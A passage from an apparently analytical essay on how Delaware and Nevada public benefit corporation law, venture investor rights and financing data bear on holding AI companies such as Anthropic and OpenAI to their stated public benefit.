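The plaintiffs had some strong facts. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) notes that the company's own lawyers and chief executive had recommended the stockholder vote that never took place. But the plaintiffs conceded that they could not show gross negligence, which left them with little to argue. PBC status may not have changed the result, since the court suggested that it would also have dismissed the claims against an ordinary corporation's directors, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026).

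Neither Gibson Dunn nor Simmerman and colleagues cite any decision on a complaint that directors had sacrificed the public benefit for profit. It is hard to know whether this is because PBCs have behaved well, because few people could sue, or because those who could had no reason to.

Gibson Dunn also cautions against reading too much into the case. Cook ruled on the complaint alone, before anyone had produced evidence, and a better-prepared plaintiff might get further. The safe harbor in section 365(b) protects directors' decisions, but it doesn't settle claims against a controlling stockholder for its own conduct. That could be important at Anthropic, where a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nobody has tested whether a stockholder could use such a claim to enforce the public benefit.

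### Damages and court orders

Even if a stockholder proves that the board ignored the power grid, the directors would probably pay no damages. Delaware lets a company include an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. Simmerman and colleagues call such clauses customary. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a stockholder who wants damages has to prove one of those.

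Under Section 365(c), a director's failure to balance does not count as bad faith or a breach of loyalty unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter sets a stricter rule. This blocks the obvious way around a charter clause that shields directors from damages. The same rule applies to indemnification, the company's payment of its directors' legal costs and liabilities, so a director who failed to balance can still ask the company to pay for the defense.

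The statute doesn't specify whose conflict of interest matters. One of an AI company's seven directors might own part of a chip supplier that would profit from a release, and abstain from the vote on it. If section 365(c) concerns only the directors who made the decision, the other six keep its protection. If it concerns the whole board, the stockholder might be able to argue that failing to balance interests was bad faith. Gibson Dunn reports that Cook raised the question in a footnote but did not answer it because the defendants had not relied on section 365(c).

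Exculpation applies only to money damages. A court can still order a company to stop doing something, undo a transaction or declare a decision invalid. But the stockholder would first have to defeat the safe harbor in section 365(b), in practice by showing that the board was uninformed or had a conflict of interest.

A judge who found that a board had never seen the safety results would probably order it to look at them and decide again. The judge would be much less likely to say how much weight the power grid deserved. The directors could then read the results, discuss them and vote for the same release a few weeks later. The delay might still be valuable if engineers used it to finish the safeguards.

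Timing would make it hard for a stockholder to block a model's release. The stockholder would have to know about the release beforehand and persuade a judge within days that the case is strong and that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money couldn't repair. Outsiders usually learn of a new model when the company announces it. A later order could still do some good at Anthropic or OpenAI, because customers use their main models through the companies' own services and the companies could withdraw one. It would do little if people had already downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

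The lack of damages also gives lawyers less reason to bring stockholder suits, which they often take for a share of what they win. Delaware courts can award fees for a result that benefits the company in some other way, but a firm would have to take the case without knowing whether a judge would value a result such as a second board meeting highly enough to cover its work.

### The benefit statement

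Even the stockholders who are able to sue need to know how the company is doing. Their regular source is the benefit statement, the report that a PBC owes them at least every two years. Under section 366 of the Delaware Code, it must contain:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects;
- the standards that the board has adopted for measuring progress;
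- objective facts, based on those standards, about whether the company met its objectives;
- an assessment of its success.

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. An AI company could commit to having outside experts test every major model before release, and stockholders could then count the models released without that testing. It could instead commit to "advance the conversation on responsible AI" and report that its staff had spoken at forty conferences. Both would fit the wording of section 366. Experts made a similar criticism of Anthropic, telling Boston 25 News that its governance arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

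A company does not have to publish its statement, use an outside standard or have anyone certify the results, though its charter or bylaws can require all three. Section 366 sets no penalty for a late or empty statement.

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so it should have given its stockholders at least two statements by now. OpenAI adopted the status in October 2025 and has until about October 2027 to deliver its first. Neither company has to show these statements to anyone else, so outsiders can't tell from the companies' websites whether they have complied. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone can become a stockholder by buying one share, and a statement sent to all stockholders would soon be public.

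A specific benefit statement could help a plaintiff. If the board had promised outside testing and then approved an untested model, it would have difficulty arguing that nobody had thought the tests mattered. This risk gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the statement vague.

### Company records and claims to investors

Stockholders have two other legal tools that do not require owning 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. Both can make it riskier for a board to ignore the balancing requirement, though neither enforces it directly.

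Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder with even a single share demand to inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The stockholder must describe the purpose in some detail and show a credible reason for suspicion, such as a former employee's account of skipped tests. Since amendments in 2025, the right has mainly covered formal documents, including board minutes and the papers that directors received. A stockholder could normally obtain the safety team's presentation to the board, but usually not an engineer's worried message to a colleague.

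The MPower stockholders' failure to make such a demand counted against them. The law firm Akerman advises defendants to continue pointing out when plaintiffs have not made one, and Gibson Dunn, another firm, expects future plaintiffs to do so. If a board's papers contained sales forecasts and nothing on safety, they would give a stockholder the evidence that the MPower plaintiffs lacked.

A records demand has a practical advantage over a suit about balancing, because the stockholder can learn something even if no lawsuit follows. However, the company can insist on confidentiality, so the public may never learn what the records contain.

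Investors can also sue under federal securities law if a company misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. A broad mission is nearly useless to the plaintiff in such a suit, because courts often treat vague promises as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, and a promise to develop AI "responsibly" sounds vague. It is easier to prove that a specific statement was false. If a company falsely told investors that it had tested a model for its ability to help attackers, those who bought the stock before the truth came out might have a good case.

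AI companies publish many specific statements of this kind, including safety frameworks that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. These statements may create more legal risk than the public benefit in the charter. But the risk comes from what a company tells investors, regardless of PBC status, so Meta and Alphabet face it too. The damages would also go to investors for the fall in the share price, and a company that openly announced it was releasing a dangerous model would not have misled anyone.

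### Attorneys general and the Nevada claim

Delaware's PBC law gives the state attorney general, the obvious official to sue on the public's behalf, no role in enforcing the balancing requirement. The attorney general can ask a court to revoke any corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but that is an extreme measure and a poor fit for a dispute about how a board weighed safety against revenue. Attorneys general can also sue any company, whatever its legal form, for deceiving consumers.

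Attorneys general have much more power over charities than over public benefit corporations. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were involved in OpenAI's restructuring because its parent was a nonprofit. Elon Musk also sued over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, and Fortune (2026) reports that he lost before a federal jury in May 2026. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so it has no charitable past that would give an attorney general this greater power.

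The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index claims that Nevada, unlike Delaware, gives its attorney general independent standing to sue a public benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. If that were right, xAI, which had incorporated in Nevada, would have been the only major AI developer whose mission a public official could enforce under benefit corporation law.

The claim about Delaware is correct, but the one about Nevada is not. Chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Benefit Corporations*, allows a suit over a company's public benefit only through a "benefit enforcement proceeding", and section 78B.190 lists who can start one. The company can sue directly. Any director, a stockholder with 2% of any class of shares, or the owners of at least 5% of a parent company can sue on its behalf, as can anyone else authorized by the company's articles or bylaws. The state has not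 given the attorney general this right, though a company could. One source the Future of Life Institute cites for its claim is a web page about the versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders who can sue | Holders of 2% of all shares or, if listed, $2 million worth when that is less | Holders of 2% of any class or series |
| Others with a right to sue | None named | The company, any director, owners of 5% of a parent, anyone the company authorizes |
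| State attorney general | No role | No role unless the company grants one |
| Damages for neglecting the benefit | Unlikely, because of exculpation and section 365(c) | None from the company or its directors |
| Report on the benefit | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to stockholders and on any company website |
| Outside standard for the report | Optional | Required, but without an audit |

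Nevada's law is stricter than Delaware's in some ways. The directors must state each year whether they think the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit, and describe any such failure. A court that finds a company broke the rules without justification can award the plaintiff's legal expenses, which makes a case without damages more affordable. But Nevada has no $2 million alternative for listed companies. An outside investor in a trillion-dollar Nevada company with one class of shares would need $20 billion of stock to sue, unless the company had authorized that investor in its articles or bylaws.

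Directors' right to sue may be the most useful difference between Nevada and Delaware law for an AI company. A Nevada director who lost a vote on releasing a dangerous model could sue without owning any shares. The director would have seen the test results and known about the release in advance, which solves two of the problems an outside stockholder faces. In Delaware, the same director would need to own $2 million of stock in a listed company, or 2% of a private one.

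## What venture investors owe their own backers and what they control

While an AI company is private, its venture investors are among the few stockholders who might own enough stock to sue over the balancing requirement, but they seldom do. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the legal scholar Gad Weiss points out that venture funds almost never take founders to court, because founders talk to each other and a fund known for suing sees fewer good deals. An investor that wants a model released sooner can more easily speak through a director it chose, withhold a consent the company needs, or decline to join the next funding round.

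A venture fund's managers owe a fiduciary duty to the limited partners whose money they invest. A director whom the fund places on a company's board owes a separate fiduciary duty to that company and its stockholders. People often merge the two when they attribute pressure from venture investors to a "fiduciary duty to maximize returns". The duties are easy to confuse because the partner who championed an investment usually takes the board seat, and so often has both.

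### What a fund's managers owe their limited partners

Most of the duty to limited partners comes from a contract, the partnership agreement. It sets how long the fund will last (typically about ten years), what the managers may buy, and how they are paid, commonly a yearly fee of around 2% plus a fifth of the profits. Delaware lets the agreement reduce or remove the managers' fiduciary duties, except for an obligation to deal in good faith. An agreement could forbid buying stock in PBCs if a limited partner insisted, but the usual restrictions concern other things, such as how much of the fund can go into one company. The agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many forbid PBC stock.

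The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 also imposes duties of care and loyalty on fund managers. They owe these duties to the fund and must serve its interests within the aims they have agreed with it. Many venture managers don't have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Act's ban on fraud still covers them. They could violate that ban by promising limited partners a portfolio of ordinary corporations and then buying PBC stock, or by hiding a personal reason for an investment. The Act doesn't dictate the legal form of the companies they back.

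Pension law imposes the strictest of these duties. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the people who run a private employer's pension plan must act prudently and solely for the members' benefit, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that "benefit" here means money. They can't accept a lower return to make AI safer, but they can invest in a fund that buys PBC stock if they expect the fund to return as much as other investments with similar risks. State laws govern public pension funds, and many impose similar duties.

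If pension plans hold a quarter or more of a venture fund, the pension rules can also apply to the fund's own managers. Funds usually avoid this by keeping at least half their assets in operating companies whose management they have a contractual right to influence. Pension money therefore gives some funds a legal reason to ask for a board seat or regular consultations, whatever they think about safety.

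None of the three sources forbids buying PBC stock, and investors had done so about 700 times by 2019, according to a count that Weiss cites. The stronger pressure on fund managers is commercial, because they have to sell their stakes before the fund ends and show good results to raise another one. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, cites research that venture investors usually look for ten times their money within five years. They call a profitable but slow-growing company one of the "living dead", and they often sell it to free up their time. A partner at Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley firm, testified that its investors would not wait a decade or more for 10% returns when they could put the money in a Vanguard index fund.

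### The sale of Trados

Trados, which made software for translators, had been in business for sixteen years when it took venture money in 2000, hoping to list on the stock market. Its revenue grew from $13.9 million in 2000 to $24.8 million in 2003, which was respectable but far too slow for the funds. By 2005, investors had chosen five of the company's seven directors.

In September 2004 a new chief executive, Joseph Campbell, asked the funds' representatives for more capital, and all of them declined. He arranged a $4 million loan instead, and the company then reported record revenue and a record profit for the last quarter of the year. He also drew up a plan to stay independent and double revenue by 2007. By his account the board discussed it for fifteen minutes, and nobody offered to fund it.

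The board sold Trados to a competitor, SDL, for $60 million in 2005. The funds held preferred stock that entitled them to the first $57.9 million from a sale. To give senior managers a reason to pursue a deal, the board had also promised them a share of the price, even if the common stockholders got nothing. The managers and other employees received $7.8 million, the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million, and the common stockholders received nothing. They would have shared $2.1 million without the payments to staff.

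Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued the directors. Laster, the judge, held that directors must try to maximize the company's value for the common stockholders, who own whatever is left after contractual claims are paid. The preferred stock's right to be paid first is a contractual claim. Directors have to honor it when it falls due, but they have no duty to arrange a sale so that investors can collect.

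Three of the directors were partners in the funds, and Laster called them dual fiduciaries. Each owed full loyalty to Trados and full loyalty to a fund. That is harmless while the fund and the common stockholders want the same thing. They wanted different things here, as an example in the ruling shows. Suppose investors are entitled to the first $50 million from a start-up that has an even chance of being worth $90 million or nothing in a year. A buyer offers $45 million today:

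| | Sell now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred stockholders | $45 million | $25 million |
| Common stockholders | $0 | $20 million |
| Total | $45 million | $45 million |

Selling and waiting are worth the same in total, but selling moves $20 million from the common stockholders to the investors.

Laster found that six of the seven directors had a conflict. They were the three fund partners, two managers who each stood to receive more than $1 million, and an entrepreneur with long ties to Sequoia. With so few disinterested directors, the board lost the protection of the business judgment rule and had to prove that the sale was entirely fair.

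The directors still won, after eight years of litigation. Laster thought their process unfair and some of their testimony hard to believe, but concluded that the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so its holders had lost nothing. Berger (2013), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*, describes the facts as a common pattern in sales of venture-backed companies. Berger was one of the directors' lawyers and later helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

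### If Trados had been a PBC

Delaware's PBC law had taken effect about two weeks before the ruling. If Trados had been a PBC, its directors would have had to consider more than the common stock. They could have defended the sale by arguing that SDL would keep improving tools that help people understand each other, or refused it because SDL would neglect those tools. Laster disliked that kind of freedom and had objected to some scholars' proposal that directors maximize the combined value of common and preferred stock, because he thought judging a board against several claims at once makes it less accountable. The PBC balancing requirement covers a wider set of claims than those scholars proposed.

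The six directors' conflicts would still have mattered because Section 365(b) protects only a disinterested decision. The board would probably have lost the safe harbor, just as it lost the business judgment rule. It might then have had to prove that the sale was fair, and since only stockholders can sue, a court would most likely have judged fairness by how the deal treated the common stock. The MPower case left these questions open because the plaintiffs conceded that the committee had no conflicts. An AI company's board could also use a committee of directors without ties to the funds.

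*Trados* is much less useful to someone who objects to the release of a dangerous model. If the release brings in $2 billion, both the fund and the common stockholders gain, so a fund partner who votes for it does not have the kind of conflict Laster described.

A stockholder could argue, more boldly, that a fund partner who sits on a PBC's board has a conflict whenever the public benefit and returns diverge, because a director must weigh the public benefit while the fund's limited partners want only returns. A court would probably reject this argument because, under section 365(c), owning stock is not by itself a conflict.

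The argument is more likely to succeed against a director who works for a supplier. Suppose a cloud-computing company invests in an AI developer and puts one of its executives on the board. If a release triples the demand for computing power, the supplier earns money that no other stockholder shares. That executive has divided loyalties even by the standards that apply to ordinary corporations.

### What an investor gets in a financing round

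Suppose an AI company raises $1 billion by selling an investor preferred stock equal to 5% of its shares. A year later, its board wants to hold back a model for six months because of the danger it poses to the power grid. What could the investor do about the delay?

The investor may have a director on the company's board. Weiss explains that the lead investor in each large round usually gets a board seat, while smaller investors may get an observer, who attends without a vote. After several rounds the founders often share control of the board with investors, and later they may be outnumbered. One director can't stop the delay but will see the sales forecasts and can argue with the other directors. Leading AI companies have given investors less representation than this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that Anthropic's charter of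 May 2024 let preferred stockholders elect one of five directors. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board but gave up that position in 2024.

The investor will probably also have protective provisions. At Trados, the preferred stockholders could veto changes to the charter, new shares, dividends, stock buybacks, changes to the size of the board and any sale of control. Such lists are similar, since about 85% of the start-up charters filed in 2022 followed one trade association's model, according to research that Weiss cites. The Trados list did not mention products, so an investor with those vetoes could not block the six-month delay itself. But if the company had to issue new shares to pay for the delay, the investor could refuse consent or ask for something in return. The investor could also block a charter amendment that gave a safety committee more power.

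Weiss uses this to argue against relying on PBC status. An ordinary corporation could give a veto over risky releases to a stockholder who cares about safety, and a 2024 amendment to Delaware law makes such contracts easier to write. He admits that if directors of an ordinary corporation are not allowed to put safety ahead of stockholders' money, they might breach their duty by granting or obeying the veto. PBC status removes much of that doubt, which seems to me a better reason for adopting it than any Weiss considers.

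#### Payout priority and profit caps

In a sale, the investor can usually either take its $1 billion back first or convert its preferred stock into common stock and receive 5% of the price. It will convert if the price is above $20 billion. The right to be paid first therefore matters only when the company has disappointed, and then it makes an early, certain sale attractive, as at Trados. That right gives the investor little reason to push the company to release a model quickly. The risk to safety is that the board sells to a buyer who is careless about it.

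OpenAI used to cap its investors' earnings, at 100 times their money for the first investors. The company hoped that people with less to gain would care less about profit, but Weiss shows how a cap can backfire. In one example, two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of the feature's cost. An investor without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. An investor capped at $50 million gains nothing if the value rises, so expects to lose $2.5 million and opposes the feature.

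The example works only because the feature is good for business on average. Where safety only costs money, a cap on returns weakens the case against spending on it, if the cap is low enough to matter. A cap of 100 times the investment would rarely be low enough.

#### Getting the money back

A redemption right lets an investor demand its money back after a set date. If our company had already spent the $1 billion on chips, such a demand during the delay could be a serious threat. But Delaware law weakens this right by restricting a company's power to buy back its stock when it can't afford to.

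A forced-sale right, or "drag-along", obliges the other stockholders to join a sale that a specified group has approved. It usually includes their promise not to sue the directors over the deal. Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in 2023 that such promises can be valid if they are narrow and reasonable, though they can't excuse a deliberate breach of duty. A stockholder who thinks the buyer will scrap the company's safeguards may therefore have given up the right to sue. No court seems to have decided whether such a promise can cover a suit over the balancing requirement.

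The best-known condition in an AI financing round was attached to the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in 2024. Reuters, which Weiss quotes, reported that the money depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years. OpenAI finished its restructuring about a year later. The nonprofit kept control, so investors did not get everything OpenAI had first proposed, but all stockholders now own ordinary shares that rise with the company's value. This is good evidence that a financing round can change the arrangements meant to restrain a company, but not that investors sped up a particular model.

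Such evidence would be hard to find even if it existed. A Delaware charter is a public record, so anyone can buy a copy and see the preferred stock's votes and payout priority. Drag-along rights, promises about future funding and contracts for computing power are normally in private agreements. A company that goes public has to describe the important ones, but it can black out sensitive terms. An investor who says on a phone call that it would find the next round easier to support if the new model were already on sale probably leaves no written record.

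### The next round

Venture money arrives in rounds, a practice called staging. Investors can decline to join the next round, and other investors will then wonder what those investors know about the company. One early study called staging "the key to the relationship" between founder and investor. Weiss's main concern is that an investor could demand the early release of an unsafe product in exchange for more money, and that even a board devoted to the public interest might agree.

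He shows why with a simple model. A start-up's board cares only about society. The start-up has one product, and adding a safety feature would make that product worth 10 units more to society. The only investor will cut off funding, forcing the company to close, unless it starts selling the product immediately without the feature.

| Product's value to society without the feature | With the feature | Board's choice if left alone | Board's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
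|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the board gives in because a flawed product is still better for society than none. Only a board that refused every compromise would be immune to the threat, but Weiss thinks such a board would leave society worse off because it would also block useful products. PBC status doesn't help here because the directors are already free to put safety first but lack money.

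The model assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. Closing the company would destroy the investor's stake, so a fund that expects a large profit has good reason to back down in a dispute over a six-month delay. Trados was easy to abandon because the funds already considered it a loss. The threat is also weaker when many investors want to buy in. It is most believable at a lab with little revenue, a few months of cash and one likely backer.

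Anthropic is no longer in that position. It has large cash reserves and can now sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, though it has many investors to choose from. Both companies still need to grow, because they have planned enormous spending on the assumption that revenue will keep rising. A long delay could leave them short of money even if no investor made a threat.

### Investors who also sell computing power

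Large technology companies have more leverage over AI companies than venture funds do, because they supply computing power as well as money. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital going into generative AI start-ups in the first nine and a half months of 2023, according to figures that Weiss cites. He also cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology or new customers for their own products. An investor with strategic aims might push for speed even if its profit on the stock were capped.

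*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* goes further, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. In its account, they weakened ordinary stockholders and then gave large stakes to staff and suppliers they couldn't do without, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Its main example is OpenAI's failure to remove Sam Altman in 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to the staff and almost all of them threatened to leave. This one case can't show that stock was the motive, since employees may also have liked Altman or distrusted the board. But the chapter does identify a gap in the PBC form, which regulates what directors may consider but not whether essential staff and suppliers can leave.

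A strategic investor can hire most of a PBC's staff and license its technology without buying the company. Microsoft, already a stockholder in Inflection, the PBC behind the chatbot Pi, did this in 2024. Weiss explains that the license fees in such deals go towards paying back the start-up's investors. Inflection remained a PBC with the same stated benefit after most of the people pursuing that benefit had left.

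### How much pressure a company can refuse

A company can sell investors shares without votes to try to raise money without giving up control, as Anthropic has done with some of its stock. Those shares give investors no say in electing directors or approving ordinary proposals. But investors can still skip the next round, and a supplier can still decide who gets scarce chips. These two powers worry Weiss most.

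Strong demand for the stock is a better defense. Weiss accepts that founders with enough appeal can get investors to overlook very unusual terms, and Anthropic had that appeal from the start. It raised $124 million in its first large round in 2021, when the median for that stage was $11 million, and $580 million in its second, when the median was $23 million. A fund that objected to the public benefit could easily have lost its place to another. But bargaining power changes, and Weiss observes that OpenAI's investors became more vocal about its structure as the company came to need more money than any start-up had ever raised.

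Some investors also share the mission. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first large round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to similar causes, led the second. Such investors might welcome a six-month delay. But they could not supply the sums that came later, and by 2023 the lead investor was a conventional venture firm, Spark Capital, and Google also took part. Their shares can also change hands. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the lawyers handling its bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares to raise as much as they could for its creditors.

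## What the data on investment rounds show

If venture investors expected PBC status to cost them much, they could invest elsewhere, and PBCs should raise money less often than ordinary start-ups, in smaller amounts, or at lower prices. Chen and Mezzanotti examined all the PBCs on Delaware's register at the end of 2024 and mostly found the opposite.

### How often PBCs raise venture money

The two researchers matched Delaware's list of PBCs by name to PitchBook, a commercial database of venture deals, and compared them with the state's other corporations. Among companies formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture money within three years, compared with 5.6% of other corporations.

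That doubling flatters the PBCs. Some of them were ordinary corporations when they raised the money and changed form afterwards, so the status can't have helped them get it. A regression that leaves out these converts and compares companies formed in the same year puts the gap at 2.9 percentage points, about half the raw difference. The estimate comes from nearly 400,000 companies and is very unlikely to be chance. It barely moves, to 2.7 points, after an adjustment for industry and home state. (The researchers had a language model guess both from each company's name. In a trial it got the industry right 72% of the time and the state 79%.)

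Impact investors, who openly seek social benefits as well as profit, explain only part of the gap. When the researchers excluded every deal with an impact investor, PBCs still led by 2.1 points.

Selection is harder to rule out. The comparison group includes many corporations that never look for venture money. A founder who writes a public benefit into the charter may also be more ambitious or better connected than the average founder, and might have raised money just as easily under another legal form. In the study, PBCs make up about 1% of new Delaware corporations but 1.4% of the Delaware start-ups that filed a Form D, the notice companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell stock privately. So PBCs may lead partly because a larger share of them try to raise outside money, whether or not they succeed more often when they try.

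### How much they raise and how the investments end

An earlier study, *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021), covers 707 funding rounds at 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019. The rounds raised more than $2.5 billion from 1,076 investors. One of the companies was MPower, the student lender whose stockholders later brought the first court case on the balancing requirement.

Nine of the top ten investors, ranked by the total value of the rounds they joined, were ordinary profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. But ten companies raised more than half of the money, and the insurer Lemonade alone raised $480 million.

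Dorff and colleagues then compared the PBCs' rounds with rounds that the same investors had joined at ordinary companies. They left out angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money.

| Stage | Median PBC round | Median ordinary round |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (a short training program that invests a small sum) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early-stage venture | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
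| Later-stage venture | $5 million | $21 million |
| All rounds | $2 million | $2.9 million |

The funding gap between PBCs and ordinary companies is small in the first rounds but wide in later-stage rounds, where an ordinary company raised more than four times as much as a PBC. PBCs were still less common among larger rounds after adjusting for stage, company age, industry and year. Investors may have put less into PBCs to limit their risk in an untested legal form. However, the later-stage figure comes from only 75 PBC rounds, and many PBCs were very young at the time.

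Chen and Mezzanotti, whose data run to 2021, found no such shortfall. The average PBC deal in their sample was $20.3 million, compared with $18.8 million for other companies. The two extra years of data may explain some of the difference between the studies. The choice of comparison probably matters too, because investors large enough to appear in the earlier study also joined some very large rounds at ordinary companies, including one worth $14 billion. Across all the deals in the newer study, the average was about four times the median, so a few very large PBC rounds could have raised the PBC average above that of other companies. I would trust the newer study on whether PBCs can raise large sums and the older one on whether the typical PBC did so before 2020.

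The newer study also followed the investments to their exits. About 4% of all deals ended in a stock-market listing, and PBC deals were 3.4 percentage points more likely to do so than other deals by the same investor in the same industry and year. The difference falls to 2.1 points when counting only companies that had been PBCs for at least 30 days before the investment. It is 2.2 points when success also includes company sales for at least twice the capital invested.

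This is good evidence against the suspicion that Chen and Mezzanotti wanted to test, that investors were making token investments in PBCs to look responsible. It's weaker evidence that PBCs are better investments, and Chen and Mezzanotti don't claim that it shows this. The analysis has one entry for each investor in each deal, so one successful listing with twenty backers can count twenty times. A listing also counts as a success whatever happens to the share price afterwards.

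### Companies that converted after taking investment

Chen and Mezzanotti found 943 conversions to PBC status by companies that had started in another form. Of these companies, 372 had also raised venture money, and nearly 80% of the 372 converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or after it. If venture investors disliked PBC status but put up with it in companies too promising to miss, start-ups would usually adopt the status before those investors arrived.

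By then the investors already held stock and could usually have vetoed the change. The researchers infer that investors do not view the status unfavorably and may even help bring it about.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because venture-backed companies tend to raise their first round early but can convert at any age. Most conversions would therefore come after the first round even if investors had no opinion about them. Some companies could not have converted before raising money because the legal form did not yet exist. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter started in 2006, seven years before Delaware created the form, and converted in 2015.

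The timing of the conversions within that 80% is more informative. Nearly 12% of the companies, or about 45, converted in the quarter when they took their first venture money, roughly twice the rate in any quarter just before or after. Age alone can't easily explain that spike. A financing round usually involves rewriting the charter to create the new preferred stock, so it is a convenient time to add a public benefit. Some investors may have asked for the change and others may just have signed what the founders' lawyers sent them, but both groups agreed to it when they had the most power to refuse.

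The investors' agreement shows that they expected the status to do them little harm. It doesn't show whether they cared about the mission or thought the new clause would make no difference.

### Investors who want a mission

Chen and Mezzanotti favor the first explanation. In their account, PBC status helps match founders with investors who share their aims. Many founders say they care about more than profit, and investors who do too have trouble telling which founders mean it. A founder who writes a public benefit into the charter has made a legal commitment, though an imperfect one. Fund managers can then point to the status when their limited partners ask whether the money is doing any good.

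If this is right, investors with social aims should back PBCs more than other investors do. The researchers searched PitchBook for firms that had raised a fund whose description mentioned impact investing. After raising such a fund, a firm was about 13 percentage points more likely than before to invest in at least one PBC in a given year. Excluding the firms that PitchBook classes as impact investors barely changed the result, so it also holds for conventional firms that add a social aim to one of their funds.

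Part of that rise could occur because a firm that has just raised a fund has more money and makes more investments, which raises the chance that at least one is in a PBC. The main test adjusts for the firm and the year but not for the number of deals. A comparison with firms that had just raised an ordinary fund would help separate the two effects.

#### What happened after states restricted ESG investing

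A firm chooses whether to raise an impact fund, so the researchers also studied a change that investors had not chosen, the campaign against investing based on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. By the end of 2024, 21 states had told their public funds to ignore these factors or give them less weight. Florida, for example, told the board that invests its pension money to consider only financial factors. Public pension funds supply more than 30% of the money that venture funds raise, so these policies could affect which start-ups get backing.

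Chen and Mezzanotti report two separate falls, each of 0.9 percentage points:

- Among start-ups that filed a Form D, the share that incorporated as PBCs fell after their home state adopted an anti-ESG policy. The average share was 1.4%.
- Among venture deals in a state, the share that went to PBCs also fell. The average there was 1.2%, so the researchers describe the drop as roughly 70%.

The policies did not forbid anyone to buy PBC stock, and a pension fund could still back a PBC it expected to be profitable, so the falls look like a change in what investors wanted. Before the policies, PBC formation had followed similar trends in the states that later adopted them and those that did not. The researchers also found no decline in the quality of the PBCs that investors backed, as measured by patents.

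These effects are large but rest on few companies, and their direction seems more reliable than their size. The study lists nine places with at least 15 venture-backed PBCs, led by California and New York, and none of them adopted an anti-ESG policy of this kind. Those nine have 589 of the 750 venture-backed PBCs in the sample, which leaves 161 in the rest of the country, including all 21 states with a policy. The estimate for venture deals passes only the loosest of the usual tests for statistical significance, and it shrinks to 0.4 points when impact investors are excluded. For PBC formation, an alternative statistical method gives a fall of 1.7 points, which is more than the average share of PBCs in the whole sample.

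The location of the effect is also puzzling. Florida's pension money goes to venture funds that invest nationwide, yet the study measures the effect among start-ups based in Florida. A founder there might drop PBC status because local politics has turned against it, without any investor asking. The researchers reply that venture-backed companies sell to national or global markets, so local opinion should matter little to their prospects. They also found that pro-ESG policies had no effect on PBCs, though most of those policies only required extra reports or excluded certain industries.

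### A status that costs investors little

The impact-fund and anti-ESG tests make it likely that some investors are drawn to PBCs for their missions, but they don't establish what the status costs those investors. A fund manager who wants to show limited partners a social mission will prefer a label that satisfies them without reducing profits. In that case, investors would favor PBCs more when their limited partners cared about social aims and less when the law discouraged such aims, as Chen and Mezzanotti found. Their tests are evidence against the idea that PBCs are simply more profitable, since ordinary investors would then want them as much as impact investors do. But all the results are consistent with the status having almost no financial effect.

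Even the strong exits fit this reading. If PBC boards regularly gave up large profits for the public benefit, investments in PBCs should have turned out worse, unless pursuing that benefit attracted enough customers or staff to make up for the lost profits.

The draft version of the earlier study, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon's *The Future or Fancy?* (2020), sets out why an investor who cared only about money might still buy PBC stock. The status might raise profits by encouraging managers to think long term or by winning the goodwill of customers and employees. San Francisco also gives benefit corporations a 4% price advantage when they bid for city contracts. Or investors might expect a PBC to behave like any other company while it enjoys that goodwill, which the draft calls "purpose washing". Because enforcement was so weak, a board could ignore its public benefit if it wanted to. The reporting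 duty did not look like much of an obstacle either, since only 8% of one sample of benefit corporations had produced the report that the law required.

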